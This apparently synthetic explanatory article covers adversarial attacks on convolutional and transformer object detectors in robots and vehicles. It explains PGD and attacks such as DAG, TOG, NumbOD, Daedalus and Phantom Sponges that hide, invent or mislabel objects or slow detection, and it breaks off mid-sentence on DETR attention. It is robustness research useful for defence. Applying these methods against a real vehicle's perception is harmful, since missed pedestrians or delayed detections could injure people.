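# Adversarial attacks on convolutional and transformer-based object detectors in robot vision

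## What is an object detector, and what is an adversarial attack on one?

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of objects, each with a rectangular box, a class label such as "person" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. Robots and automated vehicles use detectors to find people, signs and obstacles in their camera images. An adversarial attack is a change to the detector's input, computed to make the list wrong. The change may be a pattern over the whole image, too faint for a person to notice, or a visible printed patch.

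Research on adversarial attacks began with image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri) traces it to a 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, who showed that changes too small for people to notice could make a classifier mislabel an image. An attacker can cause more kinds of error in a detector, because each entry in its list of objects can have the wrong label, have the wrong position, or correspond to no real object.

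### One camera frame through a robot

Suppose a delivery vehicle's camera records a frame with a pedestrian at the kerb. The detector turns the frame into a list of objects, including one labelled "person" with a confidence of 0.91 and the corner coordinates of a box. The tracker links that box to boxes from earlier frames to maintain the pedestrian's identity and estimate their speed and direction. The planner uses the track to choose a path and a speed for the vehicle, and the controller converts the plan into steering and braking commands. End-to-end systems such as PilotNet instead map the image straight to driving commands, without producing a list of objects.

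Lopez Pellicer and colleagues stress that each model's output feeds directly into the next with minimal human oversight, so an error in perception can carry through to the brakes. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the same argument for robots in general in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers. How often such errors carry through is an empirical question. A tracker can bridge a few frames in which the detector misses a pedestrian, and a second sensor can contradict the camera. A drop in the detector's score is therefore weaker evidence than a system-level effect, meaning a change in what the vehicle does. Most of the literature measures only the score. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues find that researchers evaluate even defences built for autonomous systems mainly at the perception stage.

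### Three families of detector

All detectors first convert the image into a feature map, a coarse grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one region of the image. They differ mainly in how they generate candidate boxes and how they remove the extra ones.

Two-stage detectors first propose regions, then classify them. The best known is *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), which slides a small "region proposal network" over the feature map. Each position has nine anchors, which are reference boxes in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor, the network predicts an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind) and a correction to the box's position and size. A typical feature map has about 2,400 positions, so there are about 21,600 candidates per image. The second stage takes the highest-scoring candidates (300 in the published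 results), assigns each a class and adjusts its box again.

One-stage detectors drop the proposal step. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the original YOLO, which divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid. Each cell predicts two boxes and one set of class probabilities, so the network produces 98 boxes in a single pass. This made detection faster, at 45 frames per second compared with the 5 that Ren and colleagues reported with their deepest backbone. SSD, another early one-stage design, attaches anchors to several feature maps of different resolutions.

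FCOS, from 2019, uses no anchors and predicts a box directly from each location on its feature maps. *LipSSD* (2026) describes five such maps, with locations spaced 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 pixels apart. The finer maps are used for small objects and the coarser ones for large objects. A 640 × 640 image thus gives 8,525 locations, each with class scores, a box and a "centerness" score that estimates whether the location is near the middle of an object. According to *One-Stage Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), removing anchors simplified the pipeline and made results less sensitive to hand-tuned settings.

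The third family uses transformers, which are networks built on attention, an operation that lets every part of the input influence every other part. It began with DETR, which Carion, Massa and colleagues introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020). A convolutional network first produces the feature map. A transformer encoder then mixes information across the whole map, and a decoder combines the result with a fixed number of learned vectors called object queries. Each query yields either a box with a class or the answer "no object". *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023) reports 100 queries for COCO, the standard dataset of everyday scenes. COCO images contain seven objects on average, so most queries should return "no object".

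DETR produces few duplicate boxes because of how it is trained. For each training image, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one prediction, choosing the pairing with the lowest total mismatch in class and position. The loss then penalises any leftover prediction that is not "no object". A second box on the same pedestrian therefore counts as an error, and the network learns to avoid it.

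DINO (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) belongs to the same family. Its queries take the form of anchor boxes, which the decoder refines layer by layer. It uses deformable attention, which samples a few points around a reference position instead of the whole feature map. Training also includes deliberately displaced boxes. The network has to recover the object from a slightly displaced box and predict "no object" from a more displaced one. Detectors in this family learn to suppress duplicates, and this can fail. Without the "no object" training, the model placed three boxes on the same boy in one of the paper's example images.

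### Backbone and detection head

The family name describes only part of a network. The backbone turns pixels into features, and the detection head turns those features into boxes and labels. Engineers can pair different backbones and heads fairly freely. The table lists six combinations that Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) attacked in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, which compares attacks under common conditions.

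| Detector | Backbone | Detection head | Removal of duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | two-stage | separate step (NMS) |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 (convolutional) | one-stage, anchors | separate step (NMS) |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | one-stage, no anchors | separate step (NMS) |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T (transformer) | two-stage | separate step (NMS) |
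| DETR | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | transformer | learned in training |
| DINO | Swin-L (transformer) | transformer | learned in training |

DETR, the original "transformer detector", has a convolutional backbone. Mask R-CNN, a descendant of Faster R-CNN, has a transformer backbone here and a conventional two-stage head. Zhang and colleagues ran DINO with both a convolutional backbone (ResNet-50) and a transformer one (Swin-L). DINO with Swin-L differs from YOLOv3 in both backbone and head, so if an attack harms only one of them, we can't tell from that comparison alone which part made the difference. Authors also label detectors differently. Winter and colleagues, for example, class DETR as a one-stage detector without anchors.

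### IoU, NMS and mAP

Judging a detector requires a measure of how closely a predicted box matches the true one. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if a pedestrian's true box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 25 pixels too far to the right, the shared area is 75 × 200 = 15,000 pixels. Together the boxes cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 15,000 = 25,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. The prediction counts as correct if the IoU threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7. The same shift would leave no overlap for a distant pedestrian only 20 pixels wide, which is one reason small objects are hard to detect.

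IoU also drives non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that removes duplicates in most convolutional detectors. The procedure is short:

1. Sort the candidate boxes of a class by confidence and keep the highest.
2. Delete every other box of that class whose IoU with the kept box exceeds a fixed threshold.
3. Repeat with the boxes that remain.

NMS is a hand-written rule with no learned parameters. *End-to-End Object Detection with Fully Convolutional Network* (2020) criticizes it for applying one constant threshold to all cases, which may fail in crowds. With a threshold of 0.5, if two people stand so close that their boxes overlap by 0.6, NMS removes one of the boxes and the detector reports only one person. Detectors differ in how much they rely on NMS. Redmon and colleagues found that it added only 2–3% in mAP to the original YOLO, which predicts 98 boxes per image. FCOS, which makes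 predictions at thousands of locations, still relies on it.

Mean average precision (mAP) summarises a detector's performance over a dataset in one number. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. If a dataset contains ten pedestrians and the detector returns eight boxes, six of them correct, precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.6. Accepting boxes with lower confidence usually raises recall but reduces precision. Average precision measures this trade-off for one class as the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean over classes. The value depends on the IoU threshold. Attack papers mostly use 0.5, while the usual COCO score averages over several stricter thresholds as well, so the two scores are not comparable.

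mAP combines position errors and label errors in one score, so it doesn't show which kind an attack caused. Winter and colleagues therefore added two measures, both at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The first is average precision with all classes merged into one, which reflects only whether the detector located the objects. The second is the share of real objects found with the right label. On the VOC2007 test images, EBAD, an attack designed to change labels, cut YOLOv3's score on the first measure by only 19.5% but on the second by 51.0%. The detector still located most of the objects but mislabeled many of them. An average over a dataset also doesn't show whether the detector failed on a particular object, such as a pedestrian in the vehicle's path.

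### Adversarial examples and how to compute them

A detector learns by adjusting its parameters to make a loss small, the loss being a number that grows with its errors. An attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to make the same number large. Formally, for an image $x$ with correct answer $y$ and a network with parameters $\theta$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

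$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(x+\delta,\, \theta,\, y).$$

The sum $x+\delta$ is the adversarial example. The condition under the "max" is the perturbation budget, which prevents any pixel value from changing by more than $\varepsilon$. A common choice for $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0–255 scale.

In a detector, $L$ typically has separate terms for the class, the position of the box, and objectness. DETR has no separate objectness term and uses a "no object" class instead. The attacker can use the sum or a single term. Raising the objectness error on real objects tends to make the detector miss them, while raising it on empty background tends to make the detector report objects that aren't there. To force a particular wrong label, the attacker maximises the loss for the true label minus the loss for the desired one.

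The standard method for this search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the reference attack on classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and it carries over to detectors once the detection loss takes the place of the classification loss. Starting from the original image or a random point within the budget, PGD repeats the update

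$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Each round has three steps:

1. Gradient. The attacker computes $\nabla_x L$, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that value rose a little. Training uses the same calculation, except that it follows the gradient to the network's parameters and not to the pixels.
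2. Sign. The attacker discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps only plus or minus. Every pixel value then moves up or down by the same step $\alpha$. Under a limit that applies to each pixel separately, this is the move that raises the loss fastest as long as the loss behaves roughly like a straight line.
3. Projection. The operation $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns any value that has left the budget to the nearest permitted one.

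With $\varepsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$ on the 0–255 scale, a pixel that starts at 120 and always receives a plus sign reaches 128 after four rounds. The fifth round would raise it to 130, but the projection returns it to 128. The projection must also keep the image valid, so a pixel at 250 can rise only to 255. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) lists this requirement alongside the budget. A single round with $\alpha = \varepsilon$ is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack.

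PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss is not a simple function of the image, but experiments suggest that it comes close. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their images came from MNIST and CIFAR10, two datasets of very small pictures with one label each, so the result is only suggestive for detectors. PGD has nonetheless become what *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls "the standard benchmark attack" for testing defences.

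Papers don't all define $\varepsilon$ the same way, so comparing its values across them can be misleading. Winter and colleagues found that EBAD treats it as a strict limit on the final image, whereas CAA, another attack that changes labels, applies it to each step. OSFD, an attack that distorts a detector's internal features, ran with $\varepsilon = 5$ and produced changes of up to 7. The largest pixel change is also a poor guide to how visible an attack is. OSFD had the smallest maximum change in their comparison, but it scored 0.19 on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference, compared with 0.11 for EBAD with a limit of 10.

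### What the attacker knows and can reach

PGD uses gradients, which can't be computed without the network's parameters. An attacker who has the parameters works in the white-box setting. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks them and can either send images to the victim model and observe its outputs, or compute the attack on a surrogate, a different model whose parameters are available, and hope that it transfers to the victim. Detectors trained on COCO are free to download and can serve as surrogates. In the grey-box setting, the attacker has partial information about the victim, such as its architecture but not its parameters. EBAD in its usual form is a grey-box attack because it uses the victim's loss value to refine its perturbation.

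The second limit on an attacker is what they can physically reach. A digital attack changes the image after the camera has recorded it, so a full-image digital perturbation requires access to the image stream, through the machine or its data links. Li and colleagues describe one such design, HitM, which intercepts the camera data before the operating system processes them. Someone with that access could also freeze or blank the picture, so the perturbation's main advantage is that the video still looks normal to a human operator. A physical attack changes the scene, with a sticker on a sign, a pattern on a shirt or a projected light. A patch therefore requires access only to the scene, but it is visible, covers only part of the view and has to keep working after printing and as distances and angles change.

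Speed is another obstacle for digital attacks on live video, because many compute a new perturbation for each image. On an NVIDIA TITAN RTX graphics card, Winter and colleagues measured averages of 17 seconds per image for EBAD, 44 for OSFD and 84 for CAA. A camera running at 30 frames per second records 510 frames in the time EBAD, the fastest of the three, takes to process one. An attacker can avoid the delay with a universal perturbation, a single pattern computed in advance and added to every frame, but such patterns are generally less effective.

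### What an attack causes

Some attacks, OSFD among them, aim at any error at all and produce a mixture. Others pursue one outcome, and the examples here come from the review by Winter and colleagues:

- Missed objects. A vanishing attack removes real objects from the detector's list. Several groups have designed clothing patterns that hide the wearer from person detectors.
- Invented objects. A fabrication attack adds objects that do not exist. Daedalus does it by shrinking the candidate boxes until they no longer overlap, so that NMS finds nothing to delete and a dense crowd of false detections survives.
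- Mislabelled objects. The box stays roughly where it was and the class changes. ShapeShifter produces altered stop signs that a detector assigns to another class.
- Shifted boxes. ShiftAttack raises the confidence of candidates that fit an object badly. NMS then keeps a poor box and deletes the better one.
- Slower processing. Phantom Sponges floods NMS with candidates, and the detector takes longer over each frame. On a robot a correct answer can arrive too late to use. Detectors of the DETR family do not offer this particular target, since they have no NMS step and return the same number of predictions whatever the image contains.

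## How does a small perturbation make a convolutional detector fail?

With a budget of 8/255, no pixel value changes by more than about 3% of its range. The detector's output can still change a great deal, because a camera image often contains over a million pixel values and the attacker can shift each one in the direction that increases the detector's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and it also applies to a detector's confidence scores.

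### How small changes add up

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$ to the input $x$, the output becomes

$$w^\top (x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta.$$

Each entry of $\eta$ must stay between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The output rises most when every entry has magnitude $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as its weight. The rise is then $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of input values and $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. With more input values, the same $\varepsilon$ can produce a larger change in the output.

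In a neural network, the gradient of an output with respect to the pixels plays the role that the weights play in a linear model. Suppose an attacker wants to lower an objectness logit, the number that the network converts into an objectness probability. A 640 × 640 colour image has 1,228,800 values, and we assume for illustration that the gradient has an average magnitude of 0.0001 across them. If each value can change by up to $\varepsilon$ = 8/255, the logit can fall by 0.0314 × 0.0001 × 1,228,800, or about 3.9. An initial confidence of 0.90 corresponds to a logit of 2.2, so the logit would drop to about −1.7 and the confidence to about 0.16. A detector that discards candidates below 0.25, a common default for YOLO, would no longer report the object.

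Random noise of the same size has very little effect, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If every gradient entry in the example had a magnitude of 0.0001, random signs would typically move the logit by about 0.0035, about 1,100 times less than the attack.

Experiments on real detectors show the same contrast. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, added Gaussian noise to COCO images, and the mAP of six detectors changed by less than one point at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, tested the contrast more directly. Their perturbations cut the mAP of a Faster R-CNN from 69.1% to 5.9% on the VOC2007 test set, where the standard IoU threshold is 0.5. When they shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation,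 which moved the pixel changes without altering their size, the mAP was 68.7%.

### Where the linear picture breaks down

The calculation is exact only for a model that is linear until it converts its score into a probability. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated it on logistic regression, the simplest such classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Perturbations with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 on a 0–1 scale, far larger than 8/255, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

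Many units in a deep network output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The network behaves like a linear model within a region of inputs where the same units stay active, but its slope changes whenever a unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested how far these linear regions extend in image classifiers. Clean images and their FGSM counterparts lay in different regions, and there was significantly more non-linearity along the attack direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

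The drop of 3.9 in the example is therefore an extrapolation. The slope may flatten or steepen long before the pixels have moved eight steps from the clean image. This weakens the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, but it matters less for PGD and most attacks on detectors, which repeatedly recompute the gradient and need the linear approximation to be useful only over one short step at a time.

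### The loss terms as targets

An attacker can target each term of a detector's loss separately. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) write out these terms for YOLOv3 in *TOG*. For a 416 × 416 image, YOLOv3 predicts three boxes per cell on grids of 13 × 13, 26 × 26 and 52 × 52 cells, which gives 10,647 candidates. Candidate $i$ has an objectness score $\hat C_i$, a box and class probabilities. In training, an indicator $\mathbb{1}_i$ is 1 if the candidate is responsible for a real object and 0 otherwise.

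The objectness loss has one part for objects and one for background:

$$L_{\text{obj}} = \sum_i \mathbb{1}_i\,\ell(1,\hat C_i), \qquad L_{\text{noobj}} = \sum_i (1-\mathbb{1}_i)\,\ell(0,\hat C_i).$$

Here $\ell$ is binary cross-entropy, which grows as the score moves away from its target of 1 or 0. The localisation loss compares the predicted box with the true one:

$$L_{\text{loc}} = \sum_i \mathbb{1}_i\big[(x_i-\hat x_i)^2+(y_i-\hat y_i)^2+(\sqrt{w_i}-\sqrt{\hat w_i})^2+(\sqrt{h_i}-\sqrt{\hat h_i})^2\big].$$

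The square roots make an error of a given number of pixels in width or height count more for a small box than for a large one. The classification loss applies the same cross-entropy to each class probability $\hat p_i^c$:

$$L_{\text{class}} = \sum_i \mathbb{1}_i \sum_c \ell(p_i^c,\hat p_i^c).$$

Each term leads to a different failure:

| Target | What the attacker changes | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
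| Objectness of real objects | pushes the scores towards 0 | missed objects |
| Objectness of background | pushes the scores towards 1 | invented objects |
| Classification | raises a wrong class above the true one | mislabelled objects |
| Localisation | moves or resizes the predicted boxes | shifted boxes |

The boundaries between these failures are not strict. YOLOv3's final confidence is the objectness score multiplied by the highest class probability. If both are 0.95, the confidence is 0.90. If an attack lowers the true class to 0.25 and no other class rises above it, the confidence falls to 0.24, and a detector with a threshold of 0.25 discards the candidate even though its objectness has not changed. Similarly, if a localisation attack shifts the box until it no longer overlaps the object enough, the mAP calculation counts both a missed object and a false detection.

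### The early attacks: DAG, R-AP and TOG

Between 2017 and 2020, three attacks applied these ideas to Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLOv3. Their results are now mainly of historical interest because these detectors are dated, but later work still uses the attacks as baselines.

Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), by Xie and colleagues, targets classification in two-stage detectors. Its main difficulty is that the region proposals depend on the image. An attacker who fools the detector on 300 proposals may find that the perturbed image yields a new set, which the detector labels correctly. DAG deals with this by attacking many more proposals than the detector would normally keep:

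1. Collect targets. DAG raises the NMS threshold in the region proposal network from 0.70 to 0.90, so that fewer overlapping proposals disappear. Their number grows from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. DAG keeps those that overlap a real object and already have some confidence in its class.
2. Choose wrong labels. For each image, it draws a random rule that replaces every class with another, for example "dog" with "train".
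3. Compute the gradient. The loss for each proposal is the score of the true class minus the score of the chosen wrong class. DAG sums it over the proposals that the detector still labels correctly.
4. Update the image. It scales the gradient so that no pixel value moves by more than half a step on the 0–255 scale, and adds the result to the image.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until no correctly labelled proposal remains, or for at most 150 rounds.

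DAG needed 41 rounds on average to attack the Faster R-CNN whose mAP fell to 5.9%. More ordinary training data did not make this detector more robust. Xie and colleagues also attacked a version trained on more images, which was more accurate on clean images, with an mAP of 72.1%, but fell further under attack, to 3.4%.

R-AP, by Li and colleagues, attacks the region proposal network, so that the second stage receives no good proposals to label. The attack minimises two losses over the proposals that match real objects, which are marked by $z_j = 1$. The label loss, $\sum_j z_j \log s_j$, lowers each proposal's objectness score $s_j$. The shape loss pulls the predicted corrections to each box's position and size towards an extreme value of 100,000, so that any proposal that keeps a high score has a useless box. R-AP runs for up to 210 rounds and stops early if the image becomes too distorted.

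Li and colleagues tested R-AP on 3,000 COCO images. The mAP of a Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone, an older convolutional network, fell from 59.2% to 5.1% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and from 47.3% to 3.1% at 0.7. At the 0.5 threshold, mAP fell from 59.5% to 10.5% with a ResNet-50 backbone and from 64.8% to 17.3% with ResNet-152. The deeper networks retained more of their accuracy, but the attack used the same settings on all of them and might have lowered accuracy further with more tuning.

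DAG and R-AP both depend on region proposals, so neither can attack YOLO or SSD directly. TOG, short for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient", uses the detector's complete training loss instead. It applies the PGD update to a loss $L^*(x', O^*)$, but steps downhill instead of uphill. Here $O^*$ is a list of objects and $L^*$ is either the training loss or its negative. The TOG report defines four variants:

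- Vanishing. The list $O^*$ is empty, so every candidate counts as background. Lowering the loss lowers all objectness scores.
- Fabrication. $O^*$ is the detector's own output on the clean image, and the attack raises the loss instead of lowering it.
- Mislabelling. $O^*$ keeps the boxes but gives each object a wrong label, either the most likely wrong class or the least likely one.
- Universal. The attack learns a single perturbation from 12,800 training images and adds it to any new image to make objects vanish.

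Fabrication probably invents objects without an explicit instruction to do so because most candidates belong to the background. In an image with three objects, three YOLOv3 candidates are responsible for an object and 10,644 belong to the background, so an attack on the whole loss can gain a lot by raising background scores. A follow-up paper, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), uses almost the same formula but calls the attack "untargeted". The attack produced false objects on three of the paper's four example images, and on the fourth the detector found nothing.

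With $\varepsilon$ = 0.031 (about 8/255) and ten steps, the vanishing attack reduced the VOC mAP of a YOLOv3 with a Darknet-53 backbone from 83.4% to 0.3%. The fabrication attack reduced it to 1.4%, and the mislabelling attack to 4.6% or 1.7%, depending on which wrong class it targeted. SSD512, an SSD model with 512 × 512 input, fell from 79.8% to 9.9% under the vanishing attack. The universal perturbation was weaker, leaving 14.2% for YOLOv3 and 46.2% for SSD512, but it was faster to apply. For a smaller YOLOv3 model, Chow and colleagues took eight hours to compute the perturbation and could then add it to an image in 0.00136 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for the vanishing attack.

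The follow-up paper compares TOG's untargeted form with the older attacks and with UEA, which trains a separate network to generate perturbations. All the attacks target one Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone, and this detector has an mAP of 67.4% on clean VOC images. SSIM measures how similar two images look and is 1 for identical images. Pixel changes are on the 0–255 scale.

| Attack | mAP under attack | Seconds per image | Largest pixel change | SSIM |
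|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | 2.6% | 1.68 | 8 | 0.862 |
| DAG | 3.6% | 7.99 | 6 | 0.999 |
| R-AP | 4.8% | 4.04 | 21 | 0.994 |
| UEA | 18.1% | 0.17 | 87 | 0.652 |

Chow and colleagues call TOG the most powerful of the four attacks, but it beats DAG by only one percentage point, and its changes to the image are much larger and easier to see. DAG takes almost five times as long, however. UEA was at a disadvantage because it produces 300 × 300 images, which the experimenters had to enlarge to 600 × 600 for this detector.

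All these results come from white-box attacks on particular trained models, and TOG has since failed on another implementation of the same model. The results also depend on the measure of success. For fabrication, the follow-up paper counts an attack as successful if the detector returns more boxes than it did on the clean image, regardless of how many more or where they appear.

### NumbOD and the move away from special components

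Chow and colleagues present TOG as independent of any special structure, because it works on both one-stage and two-stage detectors. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) counter in *NumbOD* that TOG still needs region proposals or anchors, and cannot attack newer designs that lack them, such as Sparse R-CNN. Their own attack uses only the boxes and class scores that every detector must produce.

For each real object, NumbOD selects the predicted boxes that overlap it most, and makes a second selection from the boxes that also have the correct label. It then attacks the selected boxes in two ways at once.

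The spatial part pulls the corners of each selected box towards the point (0, 0) at the edge of the image, so that the box moves and collapses. It also lowers the score of the correct class and raises the score of "background".

The frequency part of NumbOD uses a wavelet transform to split the image into a smooth version, which holds the overall shapes, and layers of fine detail, which hold edges and texture. It increases the difference between the clean and attacked images in the fine detail while limiting it in the smooth version. Zhou and colleagues reason that networks rely heavily on texture, and that a person would more easily see changes to the overall shapes.

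The attack was tested on nine detectors. On COCO, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, it reduced Faster R-CNN from 51.0% to 0.4% and a YOLO model from 53.3% to 0.6%. VFNet, a one-stage detector, retained the most, falling from 51.3% to 5.5%. At a threshold of 0.75, it kept only 1.9%.

The paper calls the attack "model-agnostic", meaning that the same method applies to every detector. The attacker still needs each target detector's parameters and computes a new perturbation for each one. OSFD instead targets the backbone's internal features to help the attack transfer to other detectors.

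Relying on fine detail may also weaken an attack, because robots often resize camera images before detection, and resizing blurs that detail. In the follow-up to TOG, perturbations computed for 416 × 416 images left YOLOv3 with a VOC mAP of 0.6%. When Chow and colleagues shrank the attacked images to 352 × 352, the mAP recovered to 25.3%, still far below the 82.7% for clean images. An attack that concentrates its changes in the finest layer could lose more of its effect.

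### Daedalus: boxes too small to overlap

The attacks so far change what the network predicts and leave the rest of the pipeline alone. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) instead exploits a weakness in NMS, which deletes only boxes that overlap.

They tried three loss functions. All of them raise the confidence of the candidates so that they pass the first filter. One then minimises the overlap between every pair of boxes, which is slow because thousands of boxes form millions of pairs. Another shrinks the boxes and pushes their centres apart. The cheapest only shrinks them:

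$$f_3 = \operatorname{mean}_i\left[(c_i - 1)^2 + \left(\frac{w_i h_i}{W H}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence of box $i$, $w_i$ and $h_i$ are its width and height, and $W$ and $H$ are the image's width and height. This version was the fastest and succeeded most often.

Shrinking the predicted boxes is enough to stop NMS from removing them. On YOLOv3's finest grid, neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart in a 416 × 416 image. Two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels whose centres are 8 pixels apart have an IoU of 0.85, so NMS deletes one of them. If both shrink to 12 × 12 pixels, their IoU falls to 0.2 and both survive a threshold of 0.45 or 0.5. At 8 × 8 pixels, they no longer overlap.

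The attack on YOLOv3 made at least 90% of the final boxes false even at its weakest setting, and up to 99.9% at stronger ones. Depending on the settings, mAP fell from 45–59% to 0–17.8%. Varying the NMS threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 made little difference to the stronger attacks. Soft-NMS did not help either. It lowers the confidence of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them, so it too acts only on boxes that overlap.

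The samples were small, with 10 COCO images for most settings and 100 for two. The attack was also slow, taking about 1,337 seconds (22 minutes) per image.

### Phantom Sponges: delay as the goal

Daedalus makes the detector's output useless, which an operator would quickly notice. An attacker can also leave most of the output intact but delay it. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi et al., 2022) presents the first such attack on a complete detection pipeline.

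An existing method makes networks do more work by activating more of their units. It failed on YOLO, where most units are already active on ordinary images. The network also performs the same number of calculations for every image of a given size. However, the workload of non-maximum suppression (NMS) depends on how many candidates pass the confidence filter.

Phantom Sponges learns one universal perturbation that does three things. It raises the confidence of weak candidates only to the confidence filter's threshold of 0.25, so that the optimization adds new candidates instead of further raising those that already pass. It shrinks the candidates' boxes so that non-maximum suppression (NMS) can delete few of them. It keeps the final boxes close to those on the clean image so that the real objects remain in the output.

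In the worst case, NMS keeps one box per round and deletes no others, so $n$ candidates require $(n-1) + (n-2) + \dots + 1 = n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. Shapira and colleagues call this growth factorial, but the worst case they describe gives this quadratic formula. 100 candidates require 4,950 comparisons, and 19,000 require about 180 million.

The measured delays are much smaller than this ratio suggests, because the network's calculations take as long as before and graphics cards can compare many boxes at once. On driving images, the attack increased processing time by 45% while the detector still found 77% of the original objects. The slowdown was larger in a separate video test, where the frame rate fell from about 40 to about 16 frames per second. A 45% increase in time per frame would have reduced it only to about 28.

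An attack that delays the detector more is harder to conceal, because the detector also loses more of the real objects. When Shapira and colleagues dropped the goal of preserving those objects, 19,200 candidates reached NMS, but the detector kept only 18% of the original objects. With a moderate weight on that goal, the attack produced 13,800 candidates and the detector kept 56%. The perturbation then placed most of its phantom boxes at the sides of the image and few in the centre, where most objects appear.

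A robot acts on where things were when the camera recorded them, so a late detection gives it outdated positions. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 0.35 metres between results at 40 frames per second and 0.87 metres at 16. The effect is worse if the software processes every frame in order. If the camera records 40 frames per second and the detector processes 16, the newest result after one second describes the scene 0.6 seconds earlier, when the vehicle was more than 8 metres further back. Skipping old frames avoids this backlog, but the tracker and planner still receive fewer observations. An mAP score does not measure these effects because its calculation does not include when a detection arrives.

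Later attacks also target NMS. According to the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), Groundswell raises the number of NMS candidates on YOLOv5s from 101 to about 19,000. It uses the typical positions of objects to place phantom objects where they interfere least with real detections. *Steal Now and Attack Later* describes an attack that does not need the target detector's parameters. The attack collects reusable adversarial components beforehand and combines them into images full of ghost objects, and the paper reports success against several common detectors and Google's Vision API. The survey also counts four NMS latency attacks with public code, including Daedalus and Phantom Sponges. The delay an attack causes on a particular robot depends on the robot's processor, its NMS software and how many candidates that software accepts.

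## How do attacks on transformer-based detectors work?

Daedalus and Phantom Sponges depend on NMS, and R-AP depends on region proposals. DETR has neither, so these attacks cannot target it directly. An attacker who has the model's parameters can still use the gradient of its detection loss to decide how to change the pixels. The attacker can also interfere with attention, which combines information from different parts of the image. Both kinds of attack have cut DETR's mAP on COCO (averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95) from 42.1% to below 5% without changing any pixel value by more than 8/255.

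### What changes for the attacker

A convolutional detector usually produces many overlapping candidates for one object, and an attacker who wants the object to disappear has to suppress them all. DETR's training pairs each object with exactly one prediction, so usually only one object query detects it. The attacker has to push that query's prediction towards "no object" without causing another query to detect the object. The pairing can also make the training loss difficult to attack. Because the pairing depends on the current predictions, an object may be paired with a different prediction from one PGD iteration to the next, which changes the loss abruptly.

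DETR does not use non-maximum suppression (NMS), so duplicates remain if an attack makes several queries detect the same object. But an attack cannot make DETR output more false detections than it has queries.

The encoder matters most for the attacks that follow. It takes the backbone's feature map as a list of tokens, one vector for each position, and combines information across the tokens. Every object query in the decoder uses the encoder's output, so a disturbance there can affect all the predictions, including those for objects far from the pixels that caused it.

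### Dot-product and deformable attention

In attention, each "query" collects information from a set of "keys". In DETR's encoder, every token acts as both a query and a key. When the decoder reads the encoder's output, the object queries are the queries and the tokens are the keys. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Deformable DETR*, write the standard form, dot-product attention, as

$$\text{Attn}(z_q, x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} W_m \Big[ \sum_{k} A_{mqk}\, W'_m x_k \Big].$$

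Here $z_q$ is the query's feature vector and $x_k$ is the key's. The $M$ "heads" perform the same operation in parallel with different learned matrices $W_m$ and $W'_m$. The vector $W'_m x_k$, called the value, is the content that the key contributes, and the attention weight $A_{mqk}$ determines how much of it the query receives. The weights come from comparing the query with each key:

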